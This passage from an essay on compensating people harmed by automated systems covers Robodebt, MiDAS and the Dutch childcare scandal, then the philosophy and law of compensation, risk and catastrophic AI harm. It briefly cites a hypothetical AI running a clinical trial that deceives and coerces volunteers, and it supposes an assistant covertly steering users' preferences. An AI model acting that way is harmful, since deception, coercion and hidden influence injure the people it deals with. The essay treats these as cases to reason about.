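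A high payment is weak evidence that a scheme works well if few people receive it. Michigan may have compensated its eligible claimants in full, but the deadline excluded most of the people MiDAS accused. The Dutch scheme was far more generous and rejected roughly four in ten applicants, which may mean it applied its criteria properly or missed some victims.

Costs are clearest in Australia, where the A$108.5 million in administrative and legal costs is about 25 cents for every dollar that claimants should receive, although the government pays these costs on top of the compensation. Administration alone could cost A$480 per registered person, more than a quarter of the larger fixed payment.

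Registration rates are harder to interpret. Beach put the Australian rate at 34.4% and refused to treat it as a sign of support or dissatisfaction. The case had received wide publicity, but many of those affected struggle with any official process, as the original scheme had shown. One objector raised the same difficulty about the requirement to register.

### Deaths and divided families

The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in Robodebt. It also knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a letter about a discrepancy in 2017. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Shorten, the responsible minister, read out a passage in which the commission held the scheme responsible for harm to the families of people who took their own lives because of the despair it caused. Beach went further and referred to many documented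 deaths connected with the scheme's debts.

The latest settlement lets people who were close to someone who died claim up to A$50,000 in their own right if they can show that the debt materially contributed to the death and that they developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. Grief without such an illness does not qualify. Beach said that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering as a whole.

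In the Netherlands, much of the public anger was about children taken into care. Statistics Netherlands initially found that the authorities had placed 1,115 children of affected parents outside their homes between 2015 and 2020, and later counts were higher. But when it compared these families with similar ones, it found no evidence that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. A comparison of averages can't rule out that debt was the deciding factor in a particular family. The Ministerie van Financiën (2026) reports on separate schemes for children, former partners and bereaved relatives, so the government accepts that the damage went beyond the parent who received the demand, though payments can't restore the years that children spent away from their parents.

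### What made payment possible

In Australia, the government knew who had repaid an averaged debt, so these people can get A$1,750 without providing evidence. It had no record of who lost sleep or fell ill, so people seeking compensation for that must prove it years later. One objector pointed out that many victims had been too poor to see a doctor or keep evidence. People had faced a similar problem under Robodebt, when the government demanded old payslips. Beach expected the administrator to take a sensible approach to missing documents.

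All three schemes also had a payer that could raise the money. Michigan's settlement depended on the legislature setting aside US$20 million, as SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reports, but a state can usually raise that much. A company that owed its users an equivalent sum might go bankrupt before paying them.

An admission of fault helped victims get compensation, but it wasn't necessary. nestegg's *Robodebt class action settles for $1.2bn* notes that the Australian government agreed to the first settlement without admitting legal liability. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that the prime minister apologised in June 2020. By September 2025, Attorney-General Rowland was calling the scheme "illegal and immoral" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. The much larger second settlement suggests that evidence of what officials knew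 helped the victims more than the prime minister's apology did.

There is no neat way to choose between standard and individual payments. Catherine Holmes, who led the Robodebt Royal Commission, reluctantly concluded that no set of criteria could cover everyone, according to SBS. In her report, quoted in The Conversation's *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along*, she called the likely cost of assessing each person "astronomic" and suggested raising social security benefits instead. That would be cheap to administer, but it would miss victims who no longer claimed benefits and help many people Robodebt had not affected.

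The Australian settlement and the Dutch scheme eventually combined a standard sum with individual assessment. This seems better than either alone, because people with modest losses can be paid sooner and those with serious losses can still ask for more. But some people receive more than they lost. When Dutch senators asked how often this had happened, the government reported how much it had paid but not how many parents it had overcompensated. A high minimum payment may still be worth the cost if the alternative is to make every victim prove their losses to the institution that wrongly accused them.

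### A scheme for the carers

If the 400 carers had to register for a payment and did so at the Australian rate, only about 138 would get one.

The carers would also face a more basic obstacle, because the lender has broken no law and made no mistake by its own standard. None of the three governments paid people while it was still defending the rule that had harmed them. Australia had broken its own social security law, Michigan conceded that it had skipped a necessary check, and the Netherlands acted after its highest administrative court changed its mind.

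The settlement excludes the Robodebt victims most like the carers. They received the same letters as everyone else, replied with their real income, and turned out to owe money under a lawful calculation. Some objected that they deserved compensation for their distress, but Beach considered it fair to pay them nothing because the government had never raised an unlawful debt against them.

All three cases became public scandals, so they aren't evidence of how often people receive compensation after less publicized failures, let alone after a lawful decision by a private company. The Dutch parents' experience may be the most useful to the carers. For years the courts upheld the rule, and the parents got nothing. Compensation became possible only after the court rejected that reading of the law, which suggests that the carers may have to get the lender's rule rejected before anyone will compensate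 them.

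## Harms that payment cannot justify or repair

Suppose the lender gives in and pays every carer £500. Each carer then has as much money as she would have had without the employment rule. But the payment may not have made it permissible to apply the rule to her, and it may not make up for everything she lost. Either can be true without the other. Someone who swaps your ladder for an identical one leaves you no worse off, but should still have asked. A surgeon who operates carefully and with your consent may do nothing wrong, yet leave you with an injury that no payment can put right.

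### Nozick's question

Nozick (1974) asks in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* why a society should ever prohibit a harmful act instead of letting people do it and pay the victim full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. He needed a good answer because he was a libertarian who gave great weight to individual rights.

Part of his answer is that full compensation only returns the victim to where she started, so the person who acted without asking keeps all the remaining benefit. The lender's rule saves the borrowers £350,000 and costs the carers £200,000. If the lender had to get the carers' agreement first, the carers could bargain for a share of the £150,000 difference, up to £375 each on top of the £500.

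Nozick also argues from fear. If anyone could break another person's arm as long as they paid compensation, people would worry about it, including those whose arms were never broken and who would therefore receive nothing. An AI system that could get people arrested is more likely to cause this kind of fear than a lender's employment rule. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he uses similar reasoning to justify stopping people from enforcing their own rights privately, because this exposes their neighbours to open conflict or the fear of it. He adds that the people who are stopped should receive compensation, since the prohibition can leave them worse off.

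### Veto, payment or prohibition

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that when interests conflict, the law has to decide whose interest prevails and then how to protect that person's entitlement. It distinguishes three kinds of protection. Suppose the law entitled carers to have their employment gaps ignored. Under a property rule, the lender could count a carer's gaps only if she agreed to a price. Under a liability rule, the lender could count them without asking and pay an amount set by a court or another public body. If the entitlement were inalienable, a carer could not give it up even if she wanted the money.

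A veto protects people best, but it can block changes that everybody would have accepted. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. Each owner values her plot at $8,000, and the townspeople would pay $10 million in total, or $10,000 a plot. A deal is possible, but it can fail if enough owners hold out for more. The lender has the same problem. If half of the carers accepted £500 and the other half demanded £1,300, the bill would be £360,000, more than the borrowers save, even if every carer would have settled for £600.

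Liability rules avoid such bargaining, but the official price may be too low for someone who is attached to her land. Calabresi and Melamed accept that drawback where people can't negotiate beforehand. A driver can't buy permission because he doesn't know whom he will injure, but a thief knows whose property he wants and could have made an offer. If he only had to pay the market price when caught, owners would lose their right to refuse a sale, which is why the law also punishes him.

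Like the thief, the lender knows which applicants its rule will disadvantage and could ask them. But calling the rule theft would assume that carers are entitled to have the gap ignored, which the lender disputes.

Inalienability makes sense when a sale would harm many outsiders, when nobody can put an acceptable figure on the harm, or when people cannot judge their own interests well. Calabresi and Melamed also mention future generations, who might inherit environmental damage they cannot reverse. But they warn that a ban on sales can covertly benefit a particular group. A rule that townspeople may never sell their right to clean water could preserve a resort for the rich and put the townspeople out of work.

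### Paying for a wrong and paying for permission

Calabresi and Melamed explain most legal protections in terms of efficiency and the distribution of wealth. They admit that this doesn't seem wholly satisfactory, and it leaves largely unexplained what it means to wrong someone. Hayenhjelm takes up that problem in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, where she considers the argument that someone who would be indifferent between no harm and a harm with compensation wouldn't mind the harm, so it is permissible.

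The last step of the argument doesn't follow. Hayenhjelm points out that a preference isn't consent, because people are entitled to decide when they know enough to agree. If a voter has read only one candidate's programme and currently prefers him, nobody may cast her vote for her. The argument would also let a bully attack the same person repeatedly, as long as he paid in full each time. Victims who come to doubt their own worth might accept less and less compensation.

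Hayenhjelm thinks compensation can repair a wrong if it is apologetic, meaning that the payment or service itself expresses regret, recognises the victim's rights and shows an intention not to repeat the act. Paying in full and apologising may not be enough. She cites the Bullingdon Club, an Oxford dining club known for wrecking restaurants and paying for the damage, which did both without acknowledging any wrongdoing. The first Robodebt settlement, in which the Australian government admitted no liability, also fell short of her standard.

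This kind of repair has to come after the harm. The lender can't sincerely regret next month's refusals and resolve not to repeat them while it goes on applying the rule. It can offer non-apologetic compensation in advance, which may tempt a carer to agree but doesn't replace her agreement. Hayenhjelm concludes that compensation can't provide a general justification for imposing risks on people who have a right against them.

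She leaves payment a smaller role. If everyone has agreed to a nuclear power station, the people who live beside it can fairly receive more than those who live far away. The community should also make sure that the risks of its next project don't fall on the same people. A lender that paid the carers and then adopted a second rule that hurt them would fail that condition.

Her argument shows that payment isn't sufficient, but payment can still affect whether an act is permissible. Jeb, the farmer injured by debris from a plane, could reasonably reject allowing flights without compensation, even if he couldn't reasonably reject allowing them with it. Hayenhjelm also suggests, without arguing for it, that compensation can fully repair a wrong only once society acknowledges the right in question. If so, £500 from a lender that still considered its rule fair would leave the carers' complaint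 partly unanswered.

### Replacing means and replacing ends

Even a payment offered as an apology may not give a person back what she lost. In *Theories of compensation*, Goodin (1989) explains why by distinguishing two kinds of compensation, without claiming that anything has infinite value. Means-replacing compensation gives someone another way to pursue the same ends, as when a person who has lost her sight gets an assistant to read to her. Ends-displacing compensation gives someone different satisfactions that leave her equally well off overall. Goodin's example is a bereaved person who receives a Mediterranean cruise.

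Many economists would see no difference between compensation that helps a person pursue her original goals and compensation that helps her pursue different ones, as long as she ended up equally satisfied. Goodin replies that the second kind, ends-displacing compensation, forces her to build her life around goals she didn't choose. He compares it to someone selling your house without your knowledge. The seller couldn't defend the sale by saying he got a price you would have accepted, because you never accepted it.

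The carers' £500 is mostly means-replacing, because it covers the extra cost of a loan elsewhere, which a carer can use for whatever she had planned. Money generally works well as compensation when people can buy what they lost. When they can't, Goodin puts prevention first. He distinguishes paying a soldier's widow £100,000 after his death from using that figure beforehand to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying. He argues that a government can't rely on compensation to justify causing an irreplaceable loss, though he doesn't say it may never cause one.

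The distinction is hard to apply because much depends on how we describe a person's ends. Any garden will do for someone who wants somewhere to sit outside, but not for someone who wants to sit in the garden her father planted. Page and Heyward (2017), in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, suggest listening to how people explain the value of a thing. Someone who farms a piece of land will describe what it produces, while someone whose ancestors are buried there will tell its history. This seems sensible, although a person who expects to be paid more for an irreplaceable loss has a reason to exaggerate what the thing meant to them.

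### Losses without a price

The Kaldor-Hicks test must price such losses, because it works only if every loser has a finite price. DeMartino argues in *Harming Irreparably* that economists guarantee this by assuming that people have no absolute priorities and that enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. He asks whether one father in a million would be indifferent between having his child and having the money offered for the child's death.

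DeMartino links this assumption to continuity, the idea that a person's preferences contain no sudden jumps. Continuity alone isn't quite enough. Suppose a woman's wellbeing is the sum of two numbers, one for her family life and one for what money brings her, and the second rises with every pound but never reaches 10. Her preferences are continuous, but if she loses 20 points of family life, no amount of money will make up for it. The test therefore depends on a stronger claim, that there is no limit to how much loss money can make up for.

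If no finite sum would compensate even one loser, the change fails the test however much everyone else gains. That would block almost every large project, so analysts are under pressure to assign that person's loss a figure anyway. When a British commission was choosing a site for a third London airport, it asked residents what payment would compensate them for moving away. Goodin reports that 8% said they would not move at any price. Some might have named a figure if pressed, perhaps £5 million. He thinks they could have agreed that £5 million would make them better off in some sense, while insisting that it couldn't replace the friends they would lose.

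DeMartino divides harms into three groups. Money or other goods can make up for compensable harms. A second group can be repaired only through acknowledgement, such as an apology, public recognition or an expression of gratitude. Somebody who has lost her honour, for instance, can't buy it back. For irreparable harms, no remedy makes the person whole, although help may still let her cope.

Money has a different role in acknowledgement, where a large payment can show that an apology is serious. But offering money can also backfire. DeMartino cites research in which communities sometimes became less supportive of an unwelcome project when offered money, but were sometimes willing to accept one in return for public amenities. Madock (2021), in *The Irreplaceability of Place*, warns that offering people money for a lost homeland may add to the harm by treating the homeland as something with a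 market value.

### Eight hard cases

A lender can usually compensate an applicant for a delayed loan by paying any extra interest she owed elsewhere in the meantime. The loss of a house is harder to compensate. Another house on the same street may do just as well, unless she wanted the first one because her mother lives next door.

**Wrongful detention** falls into more than one group. If police arrest a man because a face-recognition system matched him to the wrong photograph, money can replace his wages but can't deal with the accusation, so he also needs somebody to clear his name publicly. DeMartino argues that the cause of a harm changes the harm itself. Detention illustrates this. Two weeks in quarantine and two weeks in a cell on a false charge may involve equal confinement, but only the second treats the person as a criminal. A man released after a weekend may recover completely,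 but after 20 years much of his loss is irreparable.

**A child's lost years with a parent** are irreparable, because neither can get back their time together at that age. A kind foster family may meet most of the child's needs but isn't a substitute for that relationship. Payments to the Dutch families therefore couldn't put right a wrongful separation. Returning the child stops the loss from growing, so speed matters far more here than in a dispute over money.

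Death is irreparable for the person who dies. Relatives can receive compensation for lost income, and an inquiry can establish what happened, but these remedy the relatives' own losses.

**The loss of a way of life** can be partly compensated. Page and Heyward discuss Inuit groups who said in a 2005 petition that climate change was reducing the number of caribou they hunted. Food from shops can replace caribou meat, but it can't replace the hunting, which was part of what made the communities distinctive. Where compensation fails, Page and Heyward recommend apologies, commemoration and a commitment to prevent a repetition. Madock goes further, and thinks that even a new territory is the wrong kind of substitute for a lost homeland, although the people who lost it still need somewhere to live.

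AI may cause smaller losses of this type. In the economic model of a platform that pays creators for training data, the weaker creator received about 15 times as much money but no longer sold any work. She gained if she wrote only to earn a living, but if she wrote to be read, the payment gave her money in place of the readers she wanted. Even then, nobody necessarily wronged her, because nobody owes a writer an audience.

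**Altered preferences** are a different problem because the person harmed may not object. DeMartino draws on Jon Elster's idea of adaptive preferences, in which people stop valuing what they can't have. A carer who is refused six loans might decide that she never really wanted a house. The 100 users who relied on an assistant's caveats might forget after a year why they had wanted them. The loss would then not show up in a survey or count in the Kaldor-Hicks test.

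Not every such change is a harm, since some of those users may have discovered that the caveats were useless. One reasonable test is whether a person would endorse the change if she understood how it came about. She probably would if she had learned from experience, but probably not if the assistant had steered her without telling her. The test is imperfect because a strong enough influence could also change what she would endorse. This harm may be reparable if she can recover her earlier outlook, but her satisfaction with the new one is poor evidence that she doesn't need to.

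A disadvantage nobody detects may be easy to compensate in principle. If an assistant ranks a woman's enquiry about a flat low, she might lose only a few hundred pounds. She can't seek a remedy because she doesn't know she was disadvantaged, but that obstacle disappears if somebody else finds the pattern in the rankings.

**A catastrophe could leave no one to pay or be paid**, which would rule out any later remedy. Compensation requires a victim, a payer and an institution to move money between them. A disaster that killed most people, or permanently removed their control over their own future, might leave none of these. In that case, no one would be left to receive an acknowledgement of the harm either.

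### Why driving is still allowed

If societies had to prevent every irreparable harm, it seems they would have to ban cars. Driving kills people every year, including pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Yet most people think careful driving is permissible, and they are surely right.

Part of the explanation is that a risk can have a price even when the loss doesn't. Someone might accept £50 for a 1-in-100,000 chance of death but refuse any sum for certain death. If 100,000 people accept that offer, they receive £5 million between them, and on average one of them dies. Each person may have made a sensible bargain, although none of them agreed to die for £5 million.

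Whether that justifies the death depends on whether we judge the victim's complaint before or after the harm occurs. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), considered the full burden on the person who ends up bearing it, however unlikely it had been. On this view, a pedestrian killed by a car has a far stronger complaint than a motorist who would have to take the bus if driving were banned. Scanlon avoided concluding that driving should be banned by asking what precautions people could reasonably demand. He thought that requiring more than reasonable care would restrict everyone's life too much.

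Other contractualists judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. Aaron James defended this approach in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), as did Johann Frick in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death. With the second vaccine, about 1,000 children would die, and each of them would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. But beforehand, the second vaccine could well be the better choice for every child. It would be strange to refuse it to all of them for the sake of victims whom nobody can identify in advance.

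Judging a policy only by people's prospects can justify too much, though. If a hospital could save thousands of people by picking one person at random for a fatal experiment, everybody's chance of survival might rise. Frick instead breaks a policy into steps and asks whether each step is justifiable to everyone at the time. The experiment fails this test because, once the doctors have picked someone, they cannot justify the next step to that person. Driving passes because no step requires anyone to sacrifice a known person.

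The same method works for many automated decisions. A fraud check with a small chance of error may be in everybody's interest, including that of the person it later accuses by mistake. But once an official has evidence that a particular man is innocent, she should not keep him in a cell just because a mistake had seemed unlikely beforehand. The argument for the carers doesn't depend on later evidence, because their loss was predictable and they never had good prospects that might have justified it.

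Driving also differs from a catastrophe in whether people die separately or together, which each person's odds don't show. Suppose each of ten million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of death this year. If the risks are independent, about ten people die, and the survivors can support the bereaved families and make the roads safer. If a single event would kill everybody together, each person's odds are the same, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that all ten million die. Nobody would then be left to help, learn or change the rules, and the people who might have been born later never would be. A theory that considers only each living person's odds would treat these cases alike, which seems a good reason not to rely on it alone for catastrophic risks.

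Hansson's requirement of a fair exchange of risks also helps justify driving, because most people benefit from roads. That requirement would be harder to meet for a risk that one company imposed on everyone to release a product a few months earlier. Hayenhjelm adds that imposing an avoidable risk to save money wrongs everyone exposed to it, including people it never harms.

### Charging for catastrophes in advance

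Liability gives a company too little reason to take care when the harm would cost more than the company owns, or would destroy the courts that could order it to pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil calls such risks uninsurable. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts make companies pay for these risks in advance, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse.

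In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it recruits people by deceiving and coercing them, and some fall seriously ill. They could sue for their injuries in the ordinary way. Under his proposal, the damages would also reflect the risk the developer took by releasing a system that might have had the same fault and far more power.

Some invented figures illustrate the incentive. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing £1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is £1 million. If the developer is worth £10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only £10,000. Suppose the same fault also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller incident first. Punitive damages of £100 million for that incident would cost the developer £1 million on average, which matches the expected harm. A precaution that cost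 £300,000 and halved both risks would save £500,000 in expected punitive damages, so the developer would have good reason to take it.

A developer could save the same £500,000 by halving only the smaller incidents, which would give fewer warnings of a catastrophe without making one less likely. Weil therefore wants awards to be larger where precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Courts would have to estimate that reduction and the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so the proposal would need a change in the law.

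Payment can deter a harm even when it can't repair it. Goodin notes that courts sometimes award damages to people too badly brain-damaged to know what they have lost, partly because it shouldn't be cheaper to injure someone that badly than to injure her less.

Weil's proposal works only if a smaller harm comes first, someone can sue over it, and the developer still exists and can pay. If no smaller harm preceded a catastrophe, the developer would have paid nothing in advance. If a catastrophe happened despite the incentive, the punitive damages would already have gone to earlier claimants and would repair nothing for the new victims. The proposal is a promising way to make developers more careful, but paying the damages would not make running the risk permissible.

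### What has to happen beforehand

When later remedies can't repair a harm, protection has to come before it. The table matches the eight cases with suitable safeguards.

| Harm | Can a later remedy make it good? | Safeguard beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed loan | Usually, with money | A fast appeal when a purchase depends on it |
| Wrongful detention | Partly, with money and a public correction | A ban on detaining anyone because of a score alone |
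| Child's lost years with a parent | No | An independent hearing before removal, except in an emergency |
| Death | Not for the person who dies | Informed consent to personal risks, and safety limits on risks to others |
| Loss of a way of life | Rarely in full | A veto for the community |
| Altered preferences | Sometimes, but the person may not ask for it | Consent before the change, and a ban on hidden influence |
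| Undetected disadvantage | Often, once somebody finds it | Staged deployment with a comparison group |
| Catastrophe | No | Prohibition until there is strong evidence of safety |

Consent is the least restrictive of these safeguards, but it only counts if people understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse. A patient may accept a risk of death from an experimental treatment on those terms, but a benefit claimant who must use an automated system or go hungry hasn't consented to it. Consent also can't cover outsiders, so a user may let an assistant take risks with her own savings but not with her neighbour's.

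A veto goes further because the operator cannot act without consent. It suits a small community with a lot to lose, but it works badly for ten thousand strangers because of the hold-out problem Calabresi and Melamed describe. A majority vote would avoid hold-outs, but the carers would still be heard and then outvoted, as they were with the panel. A narrower veto might work better. For example, a community could have the right to block the loss of a burial site, but not to block every nearby road.

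Staged deployment is the best way to find a disadvantage that no individual can see. An operator can give a system to some people first, compare their results with those of similar people who don't have it, and expand only if no group does much worse. But small trials miss rare harms. If a harm affects one person in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of including even one case. The operator would need about 30,000 people for a 95% chance. No trial can safely test how often a system causes an irreversible catastrophe.

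An operator can make some otherwise irreparable harms reparable by making its decisions reversible. It can keep the old system ready, store the records needed to undo a decision, and build in a delay before any step it can't take back. A benefits agency risks losing some money if it keeps paying during an appeal, but a family may lose its home if the payments stop. Decisions also have to be reversed in time, because a court's power to restore a parent's rights is worth much less if the court takes three years to use it.

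Prohibition is the most reliable safeguard, but it can also sacrifice the most benefits. Society loses little by banning detention based on a score alone, because police can still look for other evidence. Banning a powerful medical system might prevent a disaster, but it might also leave patients to die of diseases the system could have cured, and those deaths are just as irreparable. Prohibition is easier to defend when the danger is catastrophic, the benefits can wait, and the ban ends once there is better evidence.

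Nozick's point that people disadvantaged by a prohibition should be compensated applies here too. Calabresi and Melamed describe a rule under which those who benefit from stopping a polluter compensate the polluter for its losses. If a temporary ban protects everyone but mainly burdens patients who were waiting for the system, taxpayers could pay for the best available alternative treatment. Taxpayers would owe the patients at least that, although it would not be enough for some patients.
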